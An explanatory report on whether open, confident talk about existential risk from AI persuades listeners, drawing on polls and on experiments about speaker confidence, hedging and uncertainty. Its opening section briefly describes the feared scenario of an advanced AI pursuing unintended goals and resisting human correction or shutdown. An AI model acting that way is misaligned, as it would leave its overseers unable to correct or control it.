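# Whether speaking openly and confidently about existential risk from AI affects how seriously listeners take it

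## What the question means and how it could be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The concern arises because the leading AI companies aim to build systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work. Engineers train these systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell in advance what a system will end up pursuing. If a system far more capable than its makers pursued something they did not intend, people might fail to correct it or switch it off, and it could push them aside or kill them, not out of hatred but because they were in the way. Estimates of the danger vary enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023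 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean pulled up by a minority who gave very high numbers. Many people reject the whole idea, and a common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses three popular counterarguments that academic writers had largely overlooked.

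For years, many people who worried about existential risk from AI were cautious about saying so. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Advocates have since disagreed over whether plain warnings persuade listeners or put them off, and warnings from researchers inside the companies in September 2026 gave them more to argue about.

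### Openness, confidence and embarrassment

"Speak boldly about AI risk" is ambiguous advice, and people who argue over it are often arguing about different things.

Openness is whether a speaker names the danger that actually worries them, such as extinction, or talks about a milder one instead. It depends on what the speaker privately thinks. A biologist who loses sleep over engineered viruses and says so is being completely open. A colleague who gives the same speech while privately expecting AI to kill everyone is not. Expressed confidence is how certain a speaker sounds, through words, numbers, voice and bearing. Embarrassment cues are signs in speech or manner that the speaker thinks the view is strange or shameful to hold: an apology before the point, a nervous laugh, a joke about killer-robot films. (Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, gave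 these cues a large role in his 2025 essay, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.)

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. In the table below, the speaker always fears extinction most, whatever they say.

| Names extinction? | Sounds certain? | Shows embarrassment? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | "Superhuman AI will kill all of us." |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Sorry, I know how this sounds, but superhuman AI will kill all of us." |
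| Yes | No | No | "I put the chance that AI kills all of us at 20%, and I may be wrong either way." |
| Yes | No | Yes | "This is a bit science fiction, forgive me, but there's maybe a 20% chance that AI kills all of us." |
| No | Yes | No | "AI will help terrorists make biological weapons." |
| No | Yes | Yes | "I hate to be the crank in the room, but AI will help terrorists make biological weapons." |
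| No | No | No | "AI might help terrorists make biological weapons. I'd say the chance is 20%." |
| No | No | Yes | "You'll laugh at me, but AI could perhaps help terrorists make biological weapons." |

One commenter on the copy of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* posted to LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI debate it, noticed two others talking past each other. One was discussing how confident to sound, while the other was discussing a quality the commenter tentatively called "frank futuristicness". The commenter described a hypothetical speaker who disclaims all confidence but still tells lawmakers about a 50% chance of disaster from superintelligence, and another who calls the case obvious but asks only that AI companies face as much regulation as other companies do.

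A speaker's estimate of the probability of extinction is separate from their confidence in that estimate. They can say "20%" firmly or hesitantly. Kestin and Soares asked respondents separately about the probability and about how confident they were in their answer. A speaker can also be torn between 25% and 90% and still be quite sure that AI companies are behaving recklessly. So a finding that "confidence persuades" means little unless we know what the speaker was confident about.

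### What counts as taking the risk seriously

A listener can take the risk seriously by paying attention to it, believing it is real, treating it as a priority relative to other problems, or acting on it. A warning may achieve one of these without affecting the others. An outrageous claim can get a lot of attention from people who think it is absurd. A legislator can vote for an AI bill because constituents want it, without believing that AI might end humanity.

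American polls from the autumn of 2026 show that people can worry about AI without making it a political priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, reported on a poll from 8 to 12 October in which about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, against about 8 in 10 for the cost of living. These results are compatible, because a person can worry about many things at once and telling a pollster so requires no trade-off. If anything, the 4 in 10 figure overstates the priority given to extinction risk,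 because a voter may want AI laws to deal with job losses or deepfakes. The 73% figure also doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, since someone who puts the risk at 5% could sensibly be very concerned.

AI seemed to be an even lower priority in Washington. In the spring of 2026, the news outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% named AI or data centers, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The staffers were guessing about voters and may have had different worries themselves, but such guesses affect how members of Congress choose to spend their time.

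There is less evidence on whether listeners act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Such a test measures what people are inclined to do after reading, not what they go on to do. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, emphasises an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Chatbot use is a poor measure of inaction, because one person giving up a chatbot would not make anybody safer, and most people have no obvious next step to take.

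Much of the disagreement over blunt speech may arise because some people judge it by what listeners believe and others by what they do. An advocate may say that a senator is privately alarmed, a critic may point to a bill that failed, and both can be right about the same senator.

### Why stories and before-and-after surveys mislead

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. The audience filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. Among the 89 people whose responses Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This rise alone does not show that blunt talk works.

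But these listeners had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before Soares spoke. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them completed only the first survey. If unimpressed listeners were more likely to leave, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. The mix of people in the room also mattered, so a different audience could have led to the opposite conclusion about bluntness. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

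Private conversations pose a further problem because people tend to speak openly when the other person already seems sympathetic. Openness and a warm reception will then go together even if openness has no effect.

Politeness also distorts how seriously listeners appear to take the risk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard an argument for high risk may feel pressure to report a high number, and that anonymity only partly removes this pressure. A lawmaker at a dinner table has no anonymity, and courteous people say "That's very important, thank you for raising it" about almost any issue.

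It is hard to separate the effect of what someone says from the effect of who says it. Soares runs an institute and has published a book, and a nervous graduate student reading out his words might get a different response. Random assignment does not solve this problem if people are given entirely different texts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that gave AI experts one of four readings at random. Three were by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject, served as the baseline. The readings differ in author, argument and vividness. If Russell's passage had moved the experts most, it would have been unclear whether his reputation or his reasoning was responsible.

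Finally, AI kept improving while people were giving these speeches. One commenter on Soares's essay attributed the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to better AI. An evening at Harvard is too short for that to matter, but over months or years it matters a lot. National trends do not settle the question either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023; by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and could hear the loudest warnings, so something about politics evidently affected how they responded, but the trends do not show what it was.

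### An experiment that would separate the parts

A randomised experiment would address these problems. Researchers would record one speaker, preferably an unfamiliar actor, giving eight versions of a short talk, one for each row of the table. They would keep the length, quality of evidence and policy request the same, and assign listeners to versions at random. Keen and hostile listeners would then be spread evenly across the versions, everyone would hear the same speaker in the same week, and politeness would raise every group's scores by roughly the same amount. Repeating the experiment with several actors would guard against a result that depended on one of them.

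Naming extinction may itself make a speaker sound surer, so the researchers would have to ask listeners how certain and how embarrassed the speaker seemed. A talk about biological weapons contains no argument for extinction, so comparing the versions only on belief in extinction would be unfair. A fairer measure would be support for something both camps want, such as the same law. The researchers could measure attention by whether people keep watching, priority by how they rank AI against other issues, and action by whether they write to their representative when the survey offers them the chance.

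Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment similar in form. To test whether describing AI in human terms ("how they think") changes what readers believe about it, they edited the same articles into two versions that differed in language but not substance. Across 815 usable responses, the wording made little or no difference. A separate group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, and their views shifted substantially. This hints that substance matters more than phrasing, but human-sounding language is not the same as confidence, and the danger articles differed from the others in every respect.

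Their groups had between 97 and 191 people each. How many would a test of bold speech need? Suppose 50% of listeners support a law after the hedged version and 55% after the confident one. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the experiment will detect it four times in five. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

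n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. With 0.50 and 0.55 this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or 1,560. More exact versions of the formula come out slightly higher, and about 1,570 people per group is a safe round figure. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it to 2.5 points pushes the requirement above 6,200. On a plain yes-or-no question, two groups of about 170 would reliably catch only a gap of around 15 points. (Hou and colleagues got more out of each reader than that, since they compared answers before and after and mostly used scales.)

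The eight-version design needs fewer people than it appears to, because it tests each part on the same 3,140 listeners. Half of them hear a confident speaker and the rest a hedging one, and half of each group hear extinction named. Whether the parts interact is a more interesting question. For instance, naming extinction might help a calm speaker and hurt an embarrassed one. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes roughly four times as many people, about 12,500.

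### The Overton window

Even a very large experiment of this kind would miss any shift in the Overton window, which advocates of bluntness care about. In the loose sense common in debates about AI, the window is the range of positions that can be voiced in politics without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, to explain to donors how an organisation that casts no votes can still influence policy. His version was about policies. According to the center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), the window is the range of options that society widely accepts, politicians who go outside it risk a backlash from voters, and it moves as people change their minds or events change them. The center has also noted, in *Lehman talks Overton*, that people often use the term incorrectly.

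If warnings can change which views seem acceptable to express, a blunt warning could fail to persuade anyone who hears it and still do some good, because the next person to say the same thing would sound less odd. It could also do harm by associating the idea with people whom politicians would rather avoid. Either effect would fall on later speakers and on listeners who never heard the original warning, so an experiment on people watching videos alone at home would not detect it. Researchers could in principle assign whole towns or legislatures to different messages, but there are few legislatures to study. Experiments on individual lawmakers are also limited by small numbers. Congress has 535 voting members, and even if all of them took part, an experiment that split them into two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more.

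## Experiments on confident speakers, from the 1970s to the 2020s

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run parts of the eight-version experiment with witnesses, stock tips and baseball scores instead of AI. Listeners rarely held a strong opinion beforehand, and the questions usually had a right answer. The question of human extinction differs in both respects. But in these studies, researchers can keep the message the same while changing the speaker's manner, which isn't possible with anecdotes such as a story about a dinner with a senator.

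### Hesitant witnesses

In the summer of 1974, researchers taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina. *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) used more than 150 hours of these recordings to identify common styles of testimony. One became known as powerless speech, which *Differences between speech patterns of men and women portrayed in the media* defines by hedges ("kind of"), hesitations ("um") and intensifiers ("very", "really"). People use intensifiers to sound surer, but by this definition a speaker who calls the danger from AI "really, really serious" is talking less powerfully than one who calls it "serious".

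Erickson, Lind and colleagues tested the effect of confident speech in 1978 by asking participants to evaluate testimony from court transcripts. *Differences between speech patterns of men and women portrayed in the media* reports that speaking style changed how credible and attractive the speaker seemed. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) later examined two features of this style in a simulated trial. It found that speakers who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and that these habits also affected listeners' views about guilt.

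How much hedging hurts a speaker also depends on who the speaker is. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* compared speakers at three levels of expertise. Expertise changed the effect of hedges on how authoritative a speaker seemed, and the effect of hesitations on whether listeners changed their minds. A result found with anonymous witnesses may therefore not hold for a famous computer scientist.

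These experiments come closer than most to testing embarrassment cues, but not very close. An "um" can be a sign of nerves, a poor memory or a lie, and a juror has good reason to care about the last two. A witness describing a burglary also has no reason to apologise for sounding like science fiction, as someone talking about AI risk might.

### The confidence heuristic

People often assume that a speaker who sounds more confident knows more. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and Thomas and McFadyen analysed it with game theory in 1995. The shortcut is sensible when speaker and listener want the same thing. If two friends are lost and one is sure that the station is to the left, the other has good reason to follow, because neither gains by bluffing. The shortcut becomes risky when speakers benefit from being believed whether or not they are right.

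Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisors' estimates of the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and the advisors' confidence influenced how much the students thought each advisor knew.

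The design may have favored the overconfident advisor. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisors always leaned the same way on a stock, but where the moderate one said 65%, the overconfident one would say 80%. They leaned the right way in 18 of 24 cases. In those 18, the overconfident advisor's number was closer to what happened, so a student who scored the advisors case by case could reasonably have concluded that he was better. The students also seem to have had no money at stake in their choice.

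In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), jurors rated expert witnesses who showed moderate confidence as more credible than those who showed more or less confidence, and these ratings predicted the sentences that jurors chose.

If confidence wins support, politicians have a reason to display more of it than their opponents. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes this as an "arms race" that can leave voters with incompetent leaders and misguided policies. A similar race could develop over AI, with one side certain of doom and the other certain that the idea is silly.

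### When the confident speaker is wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how listeners judge confident speakers caught in a mistake. Jarrett (2007) describes them in more detail in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. The students found the sure witness more credible than the doubtful one when there was no error, but less credible when there was.

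The first experiment had only 48 students, about a dozen per version, so the second matters more. In the second, 103 participants compared a confident and an unconfident witness who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, participants believed the confident witness. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about something unrelated to the accident, which was what they were doing earlier that day. After that, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

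MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explained this pattern in 2008, after two more experiments with opposing witnesses. In their account, people presume that confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about a particular speaker. They then judge the speaker's calibration, which is how well the speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A witness who admitted doubt and was wrong has shown good calibration, and so has one who was sure and right. Judging calibration seems to require some sophistication. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not, even though they used confidence and accuracy as separate cues.

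Sah and colleagues suspected that whether people stay loyal to an overconfident advisor, as Price and Stone's students did, depends on how easily they can check the advice. Participants guessed people's weight from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each got advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body, and who gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence in it. Confident advisors said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. In this phase, some advisors were right about all five photographs and others were wrong about all five. The more accurate participants were, the better their chance of winning $100.

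The researchers recorded how credible people said the advisor was, on a five-point scale, and also how far the advice moved them:

persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advisor's estimate − first estimate|

A score of 1 means that the participant went all the way to the advisor's figure, and 0 means that they ignored it.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each guess. Confidence slightly raised the credibility of advisors who were right (4.00 against 3.67) and lowered that of advisors who were wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Persuasion depended on the advisors' accuracy, and confidence by itself had no detectable effect.

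The second study, with 377 people, varied whether they could find out how accurate the advisor was. When feedback was free, the results were much the same as in the first study. When there was no feedback, people moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one, and the quality of the advice made no difference because they couldn't judge it. In a third condition, feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph. Confident advisors were again more persuasive (77% against 54%), and 35% of people bought feedback on them at least once, against 53% for unconfident advisors. Confident advisors were more persuasive among people who never bought feedback (83% against 42%), but not among those who did. People chose for themselves whether to buy it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

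These listeners reasonably relied less on an advisor who said "I'm 30% sure", because the advisor was telling them to. But they may have been wrong to check least on the advisors whose errors would have harmed them most.

### Confidence in manner and confidence in words

In three studies from 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people who had acted confident kept their standing in a group even after the group learned how badly they had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, thought these results might differ from those of earlier experiments because of how people had expressed their confidence. Witnesses in the earlier experiments had stated it in words, while people in the 2013 studies had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice.

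To test this, Tenney and colleagues asked participants to choose between a confident and a cautious candidate as their partner for a quiz on recognising emotions in faces, with a $50 prize draw at stake. Half the participants read what the candidates had written about their practice round. The confident one wrote that he had beaten "the vast majority of people", and the cautious one that he had probably scored below average. The other half instead watched videos of the candidates talking about where they came from. The confident one sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one was hunched and timid. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

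The researchers repeated the experiment with a different quiz, with women as the candidates, and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, participants in the manner condition met the candidates in person, and both candidates turned out to be average. The table gives the share of participants who chose the confident candidate.

| Participants | Confident in words: before | After | Confident in manner: before | After |
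|---|---|---|---|---|
| 444 online | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| 201 online, different quiz | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| 311 online, female candidates | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| 256 students, laboratory | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

This pattern is unusually stable for social psychology. Tenney and colleagues attribute it to plausible deniability. They argue that speaking loudly doesn't commit anyone to a claim that a poor score could refute. In a further experiment with 462 people, both candidates insisted after the results that they had never been confident about the quiz. Participants found this more believable from the man who had only acted confident than from the one who had written that he was confident (3.63 against 2.33 on a six-point scale).

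Another of the experiments shows that sounding bold while wording claims carefully gives advocates only fragile protection if they turn out to be wrong. All 536 participants in the analysis watched the same man silently show confidence by nodding and tapping briskly at a tablet. The researchers told half of them that he was rating products online, and the rest that he was taking the practice quiz himself. After the bad score, his share fell from 77% to 63% among those who thought he was rating products, and from 83% to 47% among those who thought he was taking the quiz, which wiped out his advantage. An advocate who looks a senator in the eye and says that AI could kill everyone is plainly confident about that claim, so conveying the confidence through manner would offer little protection if the claim failed. A relaxed manner throughout, including during small talk, might be safer.

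The written statements were also boasts, and people may punish someone more harshly for being wrong about his own talent than for being wrong about the world.

### Uncertainty that costs little

In the experiments so far, low confidence has combined an advisor who seems unsure with advice that leaves several outcomes open. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested these separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom were predicting sports results for money. The advice was always good. Some advisors began with "I am not sure, but". Separately, some said that a team would win, while others gave a probability, a range of scores, or the opinion that one team was more likely to win.

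Participants marked advisors down for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving uncertain advice. They even rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" above the unqualified prediction that the Cubs would win, according to results quoted in an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). When participants had to choose between an advisor who gave an approximate chance and one who gave a certain prediction, more than four in five chose the first. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that people did, however, dislike a "probably" from an otherwise confident advisor.

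People may like an advisor without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 more studies with 17,615 people, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*. Participants first made their own forecast, for instance of the total points in a football game, and then saw the forecast of a statistical model or a human advisor. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose which forecast to submit for a bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, those who saw the range followed the advice more, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

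The researchers suggest two reasons. People who have watched sport don't believe an advisor who claims to know the exact score, and a range can show listeners that their own guess is unreasonable. The second reason is interesting for AI because someone who privately puts the risk of extinction at one in a million might be more shaken by hearing that informed estimates mostly run from 1% to 50% than by hearing "20%". However, no one in these studies was forecasting anything so unfamiliar.

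The results for official statistics are slightly less encouraging. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short texts about unemployment, migration, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a number alone, others saw it with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it could be higher or lower. The researchers pooled the results and expressed each effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

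A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had practically no effect on trust in the people behind it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the people behind it by 0.21. People's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. The team also persuaded BBC News to show different versions of a live article on unemployment. Among 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the figure noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

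Much of the same team repeated the comparison during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of infected people in their seventies who would need hospital care. On a seven-point scale, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement detectably lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

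Those figures all described the present, whereas a warning about extinction is a forecast, which listeners might judge more leniently or more suspiciously. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, Kerr and colleagues compared an estimate of the past week's daily deaths with a projection for the coming week. The projected range was wide, from 371 to 1,081, but people trusted projections about as much as present figures, and giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in either.

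The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists, and they never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. Gaertig and Simmons found more positive effects, perhaps because their participants had money at stake and could see that a range was useful. Giving a numerical range seems to do a speaker little harm and sometimes helps, whereas saying "I'm not sure" or "it could be higher or lower" seems to do some harm.

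Numbers may do better because they show that the speaker has thought about the problem. But the ranges in these experiments came from betting markets, past data, official statistics and epidemiological models, whereas a "20% chance that AI kills all of us" comes from somebody's judgment. If a listener asks how the speaker arrived at 20% rather than 2% and finds the answer unconvincing, the number could look like false precision.

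### How much a confident tone should count

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a speaker's manner ought to change their mind. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(signal if the danger is real) / P(signal if it is not)

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears a very confident speaker. If speakers are twice as likely to sound this confident when the danger is real, because good evidence makes people surer, her odds should rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If advocates are equally likely to sound this confident either way, her estimate should stay at 10%.

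| Signal | How many times likelier if the danger is real | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone that tracks the evidence | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Confident tone that advocates use either way | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Costly act | 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |

The first two rows pose a problem for anyone who advises advocates to sound confident. If all advocates follow the advice and listeners know it, listeners can no longer learn anything from the tone. Listeners who don't know it will still be moved, and Sah and colleagues found that people are less inclined to check on a confident advisor. Hesitant speakers are also at a disadvantage, because if confidence is evidence for the danger, a lack of it must be evidence against. Say speakers sound confident 60% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't. A listener who thinks the danger is 10% likely should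 then lower that estimate to about 6% after hearing a hesitant speaker, even if that speaker is just shy.

The costly act in the last row might be giving up a fortune in AI company shares in order to speak freely. This is a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone insincere would lose a lot by doing it. Speaking usually requires less sacrifice, but warning about AI was also a costly signal when it could make a professor a laughing stock. That signal becomes weaker as the subject becomes respectable.

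Even so, a ratio of 8 is generous, because a sacrifice is evidence that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose that only people who are truly alarmed would make the sacrifice. If 80% of people in the speaker's position would be alarmed in a world where the danger is real, and 10% in a world where it isn't, the sacrifice is eight times as likely in the first world as in the second. But if 40% would be alarmed even in the second world, because anxious people are drawn to the field, the ratio falls to 2. The listener is then back at 18%, no matter how much money the speaker gave up.

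Sacrifices by several people count as separate evidence only to the extent that those people reached their views independently. Two independent acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the listener's probability to 88%. If the first person simply persuaded the second, the second act should hardly change it.

### Claims that nobody can check in time

The best experimental support for sounding certain about AI comes from the condition in which Sah and colleagues gave no feedback, where confidence was most persuasive. Predictions of human extinction resemble that condition because nobody can check them before the event and nobody would survive to confirm them. Sah and colleagues mention politicians' predictions as an example, since these are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to test.

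The evidence from the weight-guessing experiments is weaker than it looks, because participants heard only one advisor and had little idea of their own about a stranger's weight. A member of Congress may hear on the same afternoon from an advocate who is sure AI will cause a catastrophe and a company lobbyist who is sure it won't. The experiments also guaranteed the speaker an audience, and they mostly measured credibility or a change in an estimate. Persuading someone to adjust a guess by ten pounds is very different from persuading them to make AI a priority or risk their career over it.

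A warning about extinction usually comes with other claims that people *can* check, such as what current systems do, what a bill says or when some capability will arrive. The witnesses in the car accident experiment lost credibility by being wrong about a detail from earlier in the day. An advocate who is equally certain about everything could lose a staffer's trust in the same way, by getting a company's safety policy wrong. Dates are especially risky because "AI will kill us all by 2030" will have been proven false if people are still alive in 2031. "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, it will kill us all" might never be tested, though a sceptic may object to it for that reason.

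Giving a probability avoids some of this trouble, because ten years without a catastrophe do not refute a 20% risk. The speaker also commits to a specific number that others can question.

Listeners can also judge calibration before the outcome is known. MacCoun and colleagues concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they did, and a listener can ask that straight away. Someone who thinks nobody could know how superhuman AI would behave will immediately hear "it will certainly kill us" as overconfident. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* similarly found that, in financial advice, product performance and sports, reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except where there were signs that the outcome was predictable. It also found that advisors can seem more expert when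 their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An advocate could use this honestly by being firm that companies don't know how to control superhuman AI, giving a probability for extinction, and admitting to having no idea what year it would happen.

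## Years of caution and the fear of seeming strange, to 2022

Some people warned publicly about existential risk from AI long before 2023. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued at length that the danger was real in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Elon Musk recommended on Twitter. For several reasons, some of them good, many others who shared the worry discussed it only with friends or used milder words with outsiders.

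### Rationing strange opinions

Peter Wildeford, then named Peter Hurford, gave the best-known version of the advice in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (2014). He was writing for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and who hold many opinions that others find odd. He argued that listeners take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd trait makes them doubt everything else about a person. Advocates should therefore choose carefully which odd opinions to promote. Someone who asks their friends to become vegan, support open borders, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and give half their income to MIRI will probably get nowhere, while someone who dresses normally and asks for only one of these may do better. Wildeford also suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI, and that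 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, might not talk about it much. He admitted that his evidence was not very strong.

The advice to be cautious makes most sense in policy work. A congressional staffer with fifteen minutes for a meeting can't assess an argument about superhuman AI, so they will mostly judge whether the visitor seems sensible. Advocates also share a reputation, so someone who doesn't mind looking foolish may damage other people's credibility as well as their own. If the first person to mention extinction in an office seems unhinged, the next one may not get a meeting, however careful they are.

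But the amount is probably not "set". In 1958 the social psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed a similar idea, idiosyncrasy credits, which people earn by showing that they are competent and respect a group's norms, and which then allow them to deviate from it. A speaker can therefore build up credit, and one whose strange prediction comes true might gain more credit than they lost by making it. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that most people already worry about seeming weird. One wrote that the idea of weirdness points had made every odd thing they did feel like a harm to the world, and had mostly made them more afraid to do anything.

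The advice doesn't clearly favour silence about AI either. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone presumably has nothing more important to say, so if they have only a few weirdness points, they should use them all on extinction and keep quiet about their other unusual views, such as veganism.

### Respectability, access and the fear of a race

AI researchers had their own reasons to dislike grand predictions. Their field had been through several "AI winters", when inflated promises led to disappointment and funding dried up. People who wanted these researchers to work on safety therefore offered them respectable technical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses a cleaning robot as its main example. It argues that nobody needs to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could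 make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Thousands of people signed a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, calling for research on how to benefit from AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". A researcher who mainly worried about badly designed robots hid nothing by using such wording. It also let researchers start on the problems without first accepting that AI might end humanity.

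Access to AI companies also seemed worth protecting. Only a few companies could build the most advanced systems, so talking privately with the right people might achieve more than alarming a million voters. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected the objections she had heard to slowing AI down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected that a campaign for regulation would fail and that AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace rejected much of the case for caution, but even she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would slow things down a fair amount. An advocate who has publicly accused those leaders of endangering humanity may find it harder to talk to them.

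The most serious worry was that warnings would speed up a race to build AI. According to Grace's summary, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that efforts to slow AI would mostly restrain the United States and the most careful companies, because they would be the ones listening, and more reckless developers would then take the lead. Talk of superintelligence could also attract new competitors. A general who hears that AI could overpower humanity may mainly conclude that it would make a good weapon. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because he did not trust Google with the technology. Unlike the risk of seeming strange, the risk of a race arises when listeners accept part of the warning, believing that AI will be powerful but not that it will be uncontrollable.

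### What silence tells people

These arguments treat saying nothing as neutral, which it may not be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is a serious danger. She assumes an 80% chance of hearing experts raise the alarm if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. When she hears no alarm, her odds fall from 1:9 to 1:36, a probability of about 3%. But if the experts are quiet because they fear looking foolish, and would be equally quiet either way, their silence isn't evidence and she should have stayed at 10%.

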